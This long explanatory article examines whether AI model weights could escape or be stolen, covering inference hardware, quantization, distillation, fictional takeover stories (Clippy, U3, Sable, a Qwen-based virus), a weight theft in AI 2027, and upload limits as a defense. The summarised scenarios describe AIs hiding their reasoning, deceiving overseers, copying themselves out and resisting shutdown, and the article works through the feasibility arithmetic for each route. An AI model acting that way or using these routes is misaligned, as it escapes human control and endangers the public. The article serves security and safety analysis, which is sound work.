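Home connections can carry the data for this kind of writing, since K3's layers pass along at least 7,168 numbers per token, or about 14 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Reading a long prompt is harder because 100,000 tokens produce 1.4 GB at every link, which takes 19 minutes to send over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits per second. Owners also switch their computers off, and each time another computer has to load the missing layers and rebuild that part of the cache.

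Data centers often split each layer across all the chips, which is faster but needs excellent connections between them. In the simplest version that vLLM describes, the chips combine their results twice per layer. K3 has 93 layers, so every token needs 186 exchanges. At 50 milliseconds each, these would take more than nine seconds per token.

Even connections inside a data center can be too slow for this method. Hyperstack's four servers exchanged results over ordinary Ethernet and produced 5.8 tokens per second, while vLLM got 118 from sixteen GB300s with Nvidia's much faster links. The network accounts for only part of the twentyfold difference, because Hyperstack's H100s are also older and have to unpack the 4-bit weights before using them.

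Speculative decoding can recover some of the lost speed. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raised K3's speed on the GB300s from 118 to 370 tokens per second. On coding tasks, each pass yielded 4.73 tokens on average. If guessing worked as well over the internet, the twenty home computers could write almost five tokens per second instead of one. They could also work on many conversations at once, since each computer would otherwise be idle until its turn to process a token.

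Pooling hardware within one home is easier. Clark describes in *Import AI 432* how Exo Labs connected a small Nvidia AI computer to an Apple desktop and divided the work according to what each did best. Together they were 2.8 times as fast as the Apple machine alone. But the model they ran had only 8 billion parameters, and the two machines didn't have to communicate over the internet.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Time to write 1,000 tokens | Basis |
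|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, 16 GB300s, with speculative decoding | 370 | 3 seconds | Measured |
| Kimi K3, 16 GB300s | 118 | 8 seconds | Measured |
| 1 TB mixture of experts in ordinary server memory | 13 | 75 seconds | Calculated, best case |
| Kimi K3, 32 H100s with Ethernet | 5.8 | 3 minutes | Measured |
| Trillion-parameter model on 20 home computers | 1 | 17 minutes | Calculated, best case |
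| 1 TB mixture of experts on a solid-state drive | 0.23 | 71 minutes | Calculated |
| 1 TB dense model on a solid-state drive | 0.007 | 40 hours | Calculated |

### Shrinking a model

The simplest way to make a model smaller is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four bits can represent only sixteen values, so the software rounds each weight to one of them and keeps a shared scale factor for each small group of weights. Rounding reduces the model's quality somewhat, but Moonshot AI limited the loss by simulating the rounding during the later stages of K3's training, so that the weights adapted to it.

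There isn't much left to gain from quantization. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 makes a file four times smaller, and a thief could do this after stealing a 16-bit file. But K3 already comes at 4 bits. Halving that twice would leave one bit per weight, and each halving hurts quality more than the last.

Distillation can shrink a model much further. It trains a small model to imitate a large one, often on text the large one wrote. In May 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the output of its much larger model R1. In Epoch AI's data, the small model scores 61% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. OpenAI's o1-mini, released eight months earlier, scores 60%. At 4 bits, the small model's weights take up about 4 GB, so they would fit on an ordinary laptop.

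Distillation has drawbacks for an AI trying to escape. Somebody has to pay for the training, and the result is a different model that may lack some of the original's abilities and may not share its goals. An AI that wanted to preserve itself might not count such a model as a copy.

### Cheaper abilities and a growing frontier

The hardware needed for a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly. On LMArena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 1,275, according to Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 1,286 a year later. If the estimate for GPT-4's size is right, Gemma 2 is 67 times smaller. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, it takes up about 14 GB and fits on a gaming graphics card.

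Price and efficiency trends also suggest that the need is falling. Epoch AI found that the price per token for the same performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper chips, so the amount of hardware needed may have fallen less. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. This estimate mostly describes the compute needed to train a model, which may not fall at the same rate as the memory needed to run one.

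In its latest estimate for home computers, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models for a single RTX 5090 graphics card, which then cost less than $2,500, matched the leading models of six to twelve months before. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B scored 53 on an index that combines several tests, against 52 for OpenAI's o1, which had come out almost eight months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. An escaped agent would also have to manage long tasks with many steps, which are a harder test than answering questions.

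Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier, but they need servers. Epoch AI put their average lag at four months in May 2026. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures this lag as the time between the releases of an open-weight model and the first closed model with the same score. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese report on his results from December 2026, gives a typical range of two to six months. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Its file is almost fifty times the size of an RTX 5090's memory, so home computers can't yet run a model of its quality.

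A small model can already be useful to an attacker. Clark reports that the security company Dreadnode built prototype malware that uses a small language model on the victim's computer. The model, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, found a badly configured program and exploited it to gain higher privileges, without instructions from an outside server. The model needed a carefully prepared prompt and special tools, and it ran on the researcher's gaming desktop. Most computers have neither a suitable chip nor a language model installed. Still, the prototype is close to the old idea of an intelligent virus, and it uses a model far less capable than the ones in the stories.

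The largest models have grown. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, from 2025, at 1.04 trillion parameters, of which it uses 32.6 billion for each token. A year later, K3 had 2.7 times as many parameters and used about three times as many per token. According to AAP, the largest Chinese models before K3 had 1.6 trillion parameters. Models also produce more text per answer now, because they reason in writing before they reply. K3 always does this, and in Hyperstack's first test, 109 of the 135 tokens it produced were reasoning. The price of a task therefore won't necessarily fall when the price per token does.

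Model size doesn't have to keep growing. K3.1 Pro improved on K3 without getting larger, and M4 uses fewer parameters per token than either. But developers can use any gain in efficiency to build a better model instead of a smaller one, and competition gives them a reason to.

It is hard to predict when a model as good as K3.1 Pro will run on a single gaming card. K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from early September 2026, so if models that run on one card trail closed models by six to twelve months, the date would fall between March and September 2027. If the memory needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, as the compute did in the older estimate, it will not fall from 1.56 TB to 32 GB until about 2030. By then the leading models will probably be much better, and they may need more chips than K3.1 Pro does now.

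## How do newer stories get a giant model out?

Kimi K3 and Tern are small next to Clippy, the AI in Gwern's *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022). Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, set out to imagine a sudden takeover using only the kinds of neural network that researchers already knew about. Clippy has 50 TB of weights, 32 times the size of K3's file, and within a week it is running on a billion devices. The story combines the old idea of a worm with the newer idea of a model too big for almost any computer, and it includes enough figures to check most of the steps.

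### Fifty terabytes on a stranger's server

A researcher at a company called MoogleBook starts an overnight experiment that trains an AI named HQU on a pod of 4,096 specialised chips, then goes out drinking. HQU reads an old web page about "Clippy", an evil AI that makes paperclips, and begins to suspect that it is a Clippy itself. Some of its training tasks take place on live websites. It breaks into the server behind a badly written site and copies its weights there. MoogleBook has alarms for this, but they don't go off because the company's researchers no longer think of 50 TB as a lot of data.

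If Clippy has five hours to finish copying before the researcher wakes up, it must send 2.8 GB per second. A good data-center connection can carry that, but the server behind a neglected website might not have one.

The next step is harder to believe. The server has access to a few dozen terabytes, barely enough for the file, and Clippy runs on it very slowly, "as if running on a laptop". Gwern describes a network of plain layers, so each token would use all 50 TB. A solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second would take two hours per token. If Clippy had to write 10,000 tokens to break into its next few machines, which is not many for an agent, it would take more than two years. If the model were instead a mixture of experts that used 3% of its weights per token, and ten drives worked in parallel, it would take two and a half days. The story needs something like the second case, since Clippy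 has already spread to a good number of machines by the Friday of its first week.

Clippy then divides itself among the hacked machines, which pass their results to one another over the internet, as in the example of the twenty home computers but on a larger scale. With 32 GB gaming cards, the chain would need about 1,600 machines, and at 50 milliseconds per step each token would take 80 seconds. With hacked servers that have 640 GB of fast memory each, it would need 79 machines, and each token would take about four seconds. Either chain could work on many tasks at once, so it would suit an AI searching a lot of computer code if each result could wait.

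Renting servers in one data center would remove most of the delay between machines, because they exchange results much faster than hacked machines do over the internet. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives Amazon's price for a server with eight H100s, which have 640 GB of fast memory in total, as about $48 an hour. Seventy-nine of these servers would cost about $3,800 an hour, or roughly $90,000 a day. In the story, Clippy finds a flaw in a new cryptocurrency, creates coins for itself, and by Saturday has sold them for several hundred million dollars.

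### Renting half the world's chips

Clippy spends the money on cloud computing at $50 million an hour. The cloud companies want to speak to such a large customer before raising its limits, so Clippy joins their video calls with a computer-generated face.

The cloud companies that IntuitionLabs compared charge from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour for one H100. At those prices, $50 million an hour would rent between 7 and 34 million of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold by early 2026 at just over 15 million H100-equivalents (units of compute equal to one H100). So even at the highest price, nearly half of that compute would have to be available to rent at once.

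Gwern set the story in an unspecified year of this century, and the supply of AI compute is growing quickly. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and two more years at that rate would take it past 100 million H100-equivalents. Clippy's order would then be enormous but not absurd, although the money would run out in less than a day.

These chips are of many kinds and poorly connected to one another, so Clippy doesn't try to train a new model on them. It uses them for search, trying many possible plans or pieces of code and keeping the best. Gwern assumes that ten times as much compute is worth about 200 points on the Elo scale, which chess players use to rate their strength. That raises an even chance of winning to about 75%. By the same rule, Clippy's hundredfold increase would raise it to about 91%. This is a modest gain for several hundred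 million dollars, and it fits the diminishing returns that game-playing programs show in practice.

The search finds a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers and many small devices. Clippy uses it to take over about a billion machines with enough processing power to be useful. One might object that if an AI can find such a flaw in a day, other AIs, some working for defenders, would already have been looking for it. Gwern's setting is a partial answer. A treaty makes companies report large training runs a month ahead, and HQU becomes unusually capable by luck in a run just small enough to be exempt.

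### A billion small copies

No ordinary device can hold 50 TB, so Clippy distills itself into smaller copies. The general-purpose copies are 1% as large as the original but only 1% less capable, and they fit on ordinary smartphones. They give orders to other copies, which are tiny specialists.

The ratio is more plausible now than it must have looked in 2022. Simon Willison, a programmer who tests new models on his blog, reported a similar one in August 2026. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model comes within a point of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters. Alibaba's model is 1.6% of the size and scores 2% lower. But the two models come from different companies, and one combined score can hide large differences in their knowledge. Clippy also needs the small copies to keep its goals, which such indexes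 don't measure.

But 1% of 50 TB is 500 GB, and a good phone has about 12 GB of memory. Each general-purpose copy would need more than forty phones, or would have to run very slowly from storage. The phones could hold only the specialists. A billion capable agents would need a large number of data-center chips. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, all the fast memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open ones.

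Clippy seems to prefer better hardware. Midway through the week, it takes over a secret supercomputer and makes it a headquarters. The machine is built as almost one gigantic chip and has 500 TB of very fast memory, just enough for ten copies of the full model.

Clippy next uses the billion devices to train a successor a thousand times its size, which is the step that most needs an invention. Gwern says this should take the largest botnet (a network of hijacked computers) far too long, and that people would shut it down first. So Clippy discovers a better way to train neural networks, which cuts the time from decades to days.

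Engineers have made some progress on training over ordinary connections. In the DiLoCo method, groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. Clark (2025) describes a newer version in which the groups exchange one part of the model at a time and keep working during the exchange, so the connection never has to carry everything at once. The startup Prime Intellect used an open version of the original method to train a model with 10 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, Clippy has 25 trillion parameters and its successor would have 25 quadrillion, 2.5 million times as many as Prime Intellect's model.

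Running the successor would also be a problem. Its weights would fill 50,000 TB. A billion devices with 50 GB of memory each could hold exactly the thousand copies the story mentions, but each copy would be spread over a million machines. A token that had to pass through those machines one after another would take 14 hours. Clippy would need a new way to divide a model across machines, as well as a new way to train one.

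The arithmetic supports the early part of the escape better than the later part. The weights could be copied out overnight, and the model could run slowly on poor hardware if it were sparse enough. But renting the chips requires a larger world supply than today's, and building the successor requires discoveries that nobody has made.

### A copy leaves with a spy

*How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, requires much less of the world's hardware. Clymer called the story his worst nightmare and said it was neither a prediction nor pure fantasy. Its AI, U3, does research for a company called OpenEye at many times human speed. U3 reasons in strings of numbers that the staff can't read, and has developed goals of its own.

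U3 takes over OpenEye's data centers before any copy of it leaves them. It installs malicious software so deep in the machines that it estimates people would need almost six months to clean them. From then on, OpenEye still pays for the chips and electricity, but U3 controls what the staff see, including the results of their experiments on whether U3 is honest.

U3 escapes without a long upload. It has been guarding the company against spies so well that Israel's intelligence service, which stole an earlier model, can't steal this one. U3 quietly stops guarding and passes a compressed version of itself to an Israeli informant on the staff. Within months, copies are running in data centers in Israel, China and Russia. The Russian copy gets onto the internet while its new owners are still testing it on a hastily prepared cloud server. It then earns money from remote jobs, financial trades and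 scams, and buys chips until it has the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s in hidden clusters around the world.

Clymer doesn't say how large U3 is. If the compressed copy were the size of Kimi K3, 10,000 H100s could run about 310 copies in Hyperstack's setup, enough for about 15,000 conversations at once in total. Renting those chips would cost $130 million to $610 million a year at IntuitionLabs' prices. That is a lot to earn without attracting attention, but 10,000 H100s are less than 0.1% of the world's AI chips.

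The escaped copies stay that small to avoid notice. They handle trading and conversations with people, which need good connections to the outside world. Work that can wait for an answer goes to OpenEye's data centers, where more capable copies of U3 give the orders. The heaviest work in the story is simulating molecules to design biological weapons. U3 does this on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in the data centers it controls, which the hidden clusters could not have replaced.

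U3 thus both leaves and stays, and it would lose most of its ability if it only left. *AI 2027*, the other widely read scenario of that year, uses separate models for leaving and staying. Chinese spies steal the weights of one model, and a later one, Agent-4, plots inside the company that built it.

Clymer interrupts the story to say that he had been relying on a "superintelligence of the gaps", in which the AI wins because it is clever and the author doesn't have to know how. He then adds more detail but warns that his guesses are probably far off. The hardware is among the more convincing details, because U3 mostly uses chips that others have already bought and installed.

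### Eight terabytes and 2,000 chips

In Yudkowsky's 2006 escape story, the AI needed little more than email. He and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote another escape story for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives the size of the weights file and the number of chips.

The AI is called Sable, and the company is called Galvanic. According to SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a study guide to the book of the same name, Galvanic tests Sable by running it on 200,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) for 16 hours on difficult mathematics. Sable gets better the more machines it runs on, and they all share one memory. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the book's calculation that Sable has over a trillion thoughts that night, which would take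 a person fourteen thousand years even if each thought were worth only one word.

Sable can't reach the internet during the test. It decides it wants more freedom, and solves the mathematics in a way that makes Galvanic's next round of training reinforce its plan. After that it doesn't have to break out, because Galvanic sells it to corporate customers. They start running Sable on their own networks, where the instances begin to cooperate.

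These instances still run on terms that Galvanic and its customers set, so Sable wants a copy of its own. It steals its 8 TB weights file from Galvanic and gets access to 2,000 GPUs. The book leaves open whether that access comes from theft, fraud, blackmail or capacity diverted from existing server farms. One unmonitored instance then runs continuously and directs all the others.

An 8 TB file would fit on 28 B300s or 100 H100s, so Sable's 2,000 chips could hold between 20 and 71 copies. That many chips is also small by the industry's standards. Clark reported in 2025 that Poolside, an AI startup, planned to begin a data center in Texas with 40,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, 20 times as many.

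They are also a hundredth of what Sable had on the night of the test. If Sable thinks better on more machines, the escaped Sable should be much less capable than the one that made the plan. This is consistent with the story, in which Sable tries to improve itself and fails, because further training might change its goals and it isn't clever enough to rewrite its own weights by hand.

Sable first runs independently on 2,000 stolen or diverted chips, and it gets more compute by going back to Galvanic. The company is about to release a smaller model, Sable-mini, and Sable replaces the finished weights with a version it has designed. Galvanic then runs Sable-mini for the public, so Sable can give its attention to everyone on Earth at Galvanic's expense. Later, Sable arranges a pandemic that gives people cancer. Sable-mini takes an hour to find a cure for one patient, and humanity devotes every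 GPU in the world to the job.

The parallel scaling is invented, as is Sable's habit of thinking in numbers rather than words. AI in Context's video retelling removed both. In the video, Sable reasons in ordinary tokens, runs as a large number of separate copies and trains its own weights directly. This version needs no new kind of AI, and its makers argue that a more capable version of existing technology might be enough. It also makes the small cluster more plausible, because running fewer separate copies doesn't make any of them less capable.

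The authors made other conservative choices. On If Anyone Builds It, the book's website, *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and wanted to show how many options an escaped AI has. Another page, *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, says they gave the company precautions such as AI supervisors and fake opportunities to misbehave so that Sable's success wouldn't depend on the company being careless. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, adds that Sable can't improve itself much until people have already lost control, because the authors wanted an argument that didn't rely on runaway self-improvement.

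Having many options makes Sable's escape more likely only if they don't all fail for the same reason. Every way of sending the file over a network has to move 8 TB out of Galvanic, so a strict limit on outgoing data would obstruct them all, though a spy could still carry the file out on a disk. The sources of chips are more varied. A defence against bank fraud, for example, wouldn't stop anyone from diverting capacity at a server farm. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reply that Sable could find routes they haven't thought of. In *Can we just pull the plug?* they suggest that an escaped AI could also run in a rogue state's data center, which would keep the model whole but give it a new owner, or avoid having an owner by running much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers.

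### A small model that rents a bigger one

George Hotz, a programmer known for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, begins with the small model in *A Mutating AI Powered Virus*, a blog post of about a page from April 2026. A laptop in the back of a coffee shop is running Qwen 3.6 27B, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, with instructions to live and spread. The model gets into other laptops on the same Wi-Fi, and their owners carry it home. There it waits until nobody is near enough to hear the fans, then searches the files for passwords and payment details.

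The small model uses one owner's identity to get into an employer's network, where it finds accounts that can rent cloud machines. It uses one of these accounts to start a bigger Qwen on an Amazon machine, and the bill goes to the employer's engineers. The small model tells the big one how it got there. The big one then looks for allies on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and thousands of other copies answer.

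Anyone can download Alibaba's weights, so nobody has to steal them. Hotz can therefore use a worm again, though a large one. Willison (2026) reports in *Qwen3.6-27B* that the model is 55.6 GB, or 16.8 GB after quantization. The smaller file is more than a hundred times the size of Brunner's tapeworm in *The Shockwave Rider*, but it would cross a 50-megabit Wi-Fi connection in about 45 minutes. The quantized model generated 25 tokens per second on Willison's machine. Clippy would have needed more than two days to generate 25 tokens on its first hacked server.

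The coffee shop is the weak point because the virus could establish itself on only a minority of the laptops it reached. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, an August 2026 review of the next version, Willison calls this a good size for a "reasonably specced laptop", and he ran it on a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory. Many laptops have 16 GB or less, which is too little for the file. Some laptops with enough memory would be noticeably busy, since the new version took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle at its default setting.

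The model is capable enough to make the story worth taking seriously. Willison ran the August version as an agent on his own hardware, where it answered questions about a large program and wrote and tested a small one. Breaking into a stranger's laptop is harder than this ordinary programming, and Hotz assumes that his Qwen can do it.

He also assumes that a bigger model is a better one, which was doubtful for Qwen in April 2026. The largest open Qwen model that Willison mentions had 397 billion parameters and an 807 GB file. In Alibaba's own tests, the 27-billion-parameter model beat it on all the major coding benchmarks. The little Qwen would therefore have rented a machine for a model that was worse at programming.

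By late 2026 there were better candidates for the small model's partner. Kimi K3 fits on one server with eight B300s, so renting a single machine would provide a partner close to the frontier. A large company could easily overlook the bill, but a small one would probably notice it. Even a server with eight H100s, which is too small for K3, costs about $8,000 a week at the Amazon price quoted by IntuitionLabs.

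Clippy's escape begins with the giant model, which becomes a worm only when it has nowhere good to run itself. In Hotz's scenario, the worm comes first and looks for money and credentials. It doesn't need to carry the most capable model, because that model is already on the internet and can run on rented hardware. A rogue replication scenario could start the same way, without any model escaping from a developer.

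### What would have stopped them

| AI and year | Weights | Route out | Host | Source of compute | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clippy (2022) | 50 TB | Copies itself to a hacked web server | That server, then other hacked machines, cloud chips and a billion devices | Stolen cryptocurrency, then hijacked devices | No live internet access in training, or an alarm for 50 TB transfers |
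| U3 (2025) | Not stated | Gives a compressed copy to a spy | OpenEye's and three states' data centers, then hidden clusters | OpenEye's chips, plus about 10,000 H100-equivalents of its own | A reliable way to read its reasoning before it controlled the machines |
| Sable (2025) | 8 TB | Instances at customers steal the file | 2,000 GPUs, then everywhere Sable-mini runs | Theft, fraud or diverted capacity, then Galvanic's own release | A strict upload limit, and a check of Sable-mini's weights before release |
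| Qwen (2026) | 17 GB, then a larger model | None needed, since the weights are public | Laptops, then a rented cloud machine | The owners' laptops and an employer's cloud account | A spending limit on the account, but only for the larger model |

Clippy is easiest to stop in its first hours outside, when only one copy exists, on a server whose owner could switch it off, and that copy can barely think. Because Clippy knows this and can't tell whether MoogleBook has noticed the theft, it gives up a slow, stealthy plan that would have had better odds if nobody was looking. The large file creates this dangerous period, which a small program would have got through in seconds.

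People in the stories also get warnings they don't act on. In Gwern's story, a government AI works out what is happening and tells its operators to push the big red button. They suspect a false alarm and run the analysis again, and Clippy destroys the machine in the meantime. In Clymer's story, a rival company's AI accuses U3 of hiding its real goals, but officials assume the rival wants to slow OpenEye down. In both cases people could still have cut the power, but they weren't sure enough to do it.

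Later in these stories, switching the AI off would hurt the people who did it. By the time of the pandemic in the book, turning off Sable-mini would mean giving up the cancer treatments. In Hotz's story, the laptops belong to thousands of people, who would each have to find and clean their own. He doubts that anyone would turn off the internet.

The AI's hardware also depends on people, because chips need electricity, repairs and eventually replacement. Hotz opens by remarking that if all the humans died today, the machines would die soon after. Sable prepares for this problem by designing a disease that lets it choose whom to save, and by having factories build robots to replace the workers who die. U3 builds hidden bases and protects chosen human allies from the diseases in advance, then recruits them to work in the bases once the pandemic has begun. A reader of Clymer's story still objected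 that the surviving 3% of humanity could not keep enough industry going, and that U3 would soon stop working. That objection is hard to dismiss if an AI needs advanced chips, because making them takes a supply chain that spans several continents. Such an AI would have a reason to keep people alive for some years, though not necessarily to leave them in charge.

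## Can terabytes of weights be stolen unnoticed?

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes a weight theft in detail, including the transfer speed. The victim is OpenBrain, a fictional American company that leads the world in AI. China's intelligence services want its weights for DeepCent, a fictional Chinese rival.

China has had spies at OpenBrain for years and regularly takes its research secrets. The weights are harder to steal because they are a file of several terabytes on a well-guarded server. China's leaders suspect they can steal weights only once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they wait for Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's research.

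In February 2027, the attackers use an insider's administrator credentials to access about 25 servers, each running a copy of Agent-2. They get the encryption keys, and each server then sends out a different 4% of the weights. Each sends less than 1 GB per second from a data center that can send about 100, so there is no large spike in traffic. Each piece is out within a couple of minutes, and the whole operation takes less than two hours. An AI monitoring OpenBrain's traffic reports an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House, but China still gets the weights.

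The theft is noticed, but it only has to finish before anyone can stop it. The size of the file hardly matters at these speeds, since 25 servers sending 1 GB per second each could transfer Agent-2's 3 TB in two minutes and a 10 TB file in under seven.

### Three months instead of two hours

OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, is about 10 TB, and China never gets it. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a footnote that OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centers, so a similar theft would now take more than three months. Sending 10 TB in 90 days requires only 1.3 MB per second, about what a home connection can upload.

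OpenBrain can't close every connection, because data centers that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly, and slowing those links would delay the research. The company monitors them more closely and adds another layer of encryption. Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that an operation with a billion dollars and 1,000 experts might still succeed. To guard against such an operation, the United States relies on its intelligence agencies to learn of the plan in advance.

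The billion-dollar operation is at the top of a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Dean summarises the scale in the scenario's security supplement.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Their budget | Their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Months |
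| SL4 | Routine operations by state intelligence agencies | Up to $10 million | A year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

In Dean's version, a company reaches a level if it has a 95% chance of stopping such attackers from taking its best model's weights in under two months. This deadline makes file size matter again, because a thief has to send a larger file faster. Dean forecast that the file would be 8 TB in December 2026 and 10 TB in April 2027, at 8 bits per parameter. The file in the theft scene is much smaller, at 3 TB. In the forecast, the file then shrinks to 5 TB by December 2027 because AI researchers find ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters. A thief with two months would have to send 5 TB a month in April but only 2.5 TB a month by the end of the year, so OpenBrain loses some of its protection as its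 models become more efficient.

Dean also reports a poll from an AI security workshop in Berkeley in November 2024. Of 27 participants, 21 agreed that a state would most likely steal frontier weights from a US company before 2030, and two disagreed. Workshop attendees may worry about theft more than other security experts do. In a second poll, ten participants gave a 47% chance that, if weights were stolen in 2027, the US government would discover the theft within a month.

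### What had happened by December 2026

Dean's size forecast is hard to check because the leading American companies keep their models' sizes secret. The open-weight model Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 TB at 8 bits per parameter, about a third of the forecast. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, so either the best closed models are much larger than K3 or the forecast was too high.

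The poll's prediction has three years left. The best-known accusation against Chinese companies so far concerns distillation, which doesn't require the weights. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US agencies warned in September that six Chinese companies had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 GB of text, which the company being copied sends out itself in response to requests.

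Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that a White House official accused Moonshot AI of using distillation to build K3. If the accusation is right, distillation helped a Chinese company come close to the frontier without needing to steal a multi-terabyte file. Competitors would then have less need to steal weights than they do in AI 2027, though a state might still want an exact copy of the best model.

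### How an upload limit works

Closing fast connections is a rough form of upload limit. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes a stricter one, a cap on the total data that can leave the servers holding the weights. Ideally the cap would be so low that attackers couldn't get the weights out even if they controlled those servers completely.

The time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the daily upload limit. If Calder allows 100 GB a day, Tern's 5 TB will take 50 days to upload.

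| Weights file | At 1 TB a day | At 100 GB a day | At 10 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The size of Kimi K3 (1.56 TB) | 1.6 days | 16 days | 156 days |
| Tern (5 TB) | 5 days | 50 days | 500 days |
| Agent-3 (10 TB) | 10 days | 100 days | 1,000 days |

These are minimum times, because they assume the thief uses the whole allowance. Calder's customers would complain if they stopped getting proper answers, so most of the traffic has to stay genuine. A thief who could use only a tenth of it would need 500 days at 100 GB a day.

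A longer theft also gives Calder more chances to notice. Suppose Calder has a 1% chance of detecting the leak on any given day, independent of the other days. A 50-day theft would succeed about 60% of the time, and a 500-day theft less than 1% of the time. But if Calder's monitoring can't detect this kind of leak at all, the limit only delays the loss.

At least one company, Anthropic, has put the idea into practice. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists controls on outgoing bandwidth among the measures the company introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Dean had expected American companies to start restricting these connections in 2026. But Anthropic designed the measures for attackers other than states, so they are not meant to stop an operation like the theft of Agent-2.

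### Why the limit can't be zero

Calder sells Tern's answers, so its limit on outgoing data can't be lower than its normal output. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, point out that a company can monitor and slow this output but can't stop it, and that a leak too slow for bulk theft can still reveal small secrets.

Redwood Research cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. At six bytes per word, that is 600 GB. If Calder had that much traffic and served it all from one site, it would have to allow at least 600 GB out of that site each day, and a thief could take Tern in just over eight days. If Calder divided the traffic equally among ten sites, that minimum would be 60 GB a day at each, and a thief at one site would need 83 days.

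A thief who broke into all ten sites could steal a tenth of the file from each and again finish in eight days. The thieves in AI 2027 similarly divide the file among servers. But ten break-ins are harder to carry out and hide than one, especially if the sites have different staff and passwords.

Altman's figure dates from early 2024, and AI companies send out far more text now. They can offset some of this growth by sending less data per answer. Calder doesn't need to send back prompts, which customers already have, and it can keep discarded drafts and most of the model's reasoning inside its network.

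Redwood Research's main suggestion is to put a copy of a weaker model, whose theft would matter little to Calder, on each side of the limit. Both copies make the same predictions about what Tern will write next. The protected servers then send only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the copy outside reconstructs the answer. In a small experiment with old open models, this compressed the text to less than one bit per token. Even at one bit, Calder's 600 GB a day would shrink to about 17 GB, and stealing Tern from a single site would take 300 days.

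Limiting outgoing data works much less well when a server also sends pictures and video. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that half an hour of generated video takes over 1 GB, compared with 30 kilobytes for ten pages of text. A server that sent video to thousands of customers would need a limit too high to protect the weights. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model's weights on separate servers, so that the video never passes through the connection with the data limit.

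The proposal's author at Redwood Research, who admitted to not being a security expert, guessed that it had about a 25% chance of cheaply forcing thieves to break into the building, and a 60% chance of being a useful defense even without such a guarantee. The author's example assumed an enormous model, a future GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights, that writes a short book for every person on Earth. With very good compression, all eight billion books come to 10 TB, which is too small to carry the weights. If the weights were only 8 TB, as in Dean's forecast for December 2026, the same output could carry all of them.

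### Smaller files and marked files

Thieves can also compress the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues found that they could make weights 16 to 100 times smaller if the thief did some further training afterwards to restore the model's quality. They estimated that this could cut a theft from months to days. If Tern's file shrank sixteenfold, it would be about 310 GB and take just over three days to send at 100 GB a day.

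A frontier model may compress less than this. The experiments started from 16 bits per parameter, so a sixteenfold reduction leaves one bit, which is only a fourfold reduction from K3's four bits. The models that Brown and colleagues tested for lost ability were also small. One with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than two points on a general knowledge test at about one bit per parameter, but one with 7 billion, which was retrained less, lost five points at three bits. For the largest reductions, they measured how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, but did not fully test what the model could still do. Even with a fourfold reduction, Calder would have to cut its upload limit to a quarter to get the same protection.

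Brown and colleagues tested three defenses:

- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training raised the size of the compressed file by only 3 to 10%.
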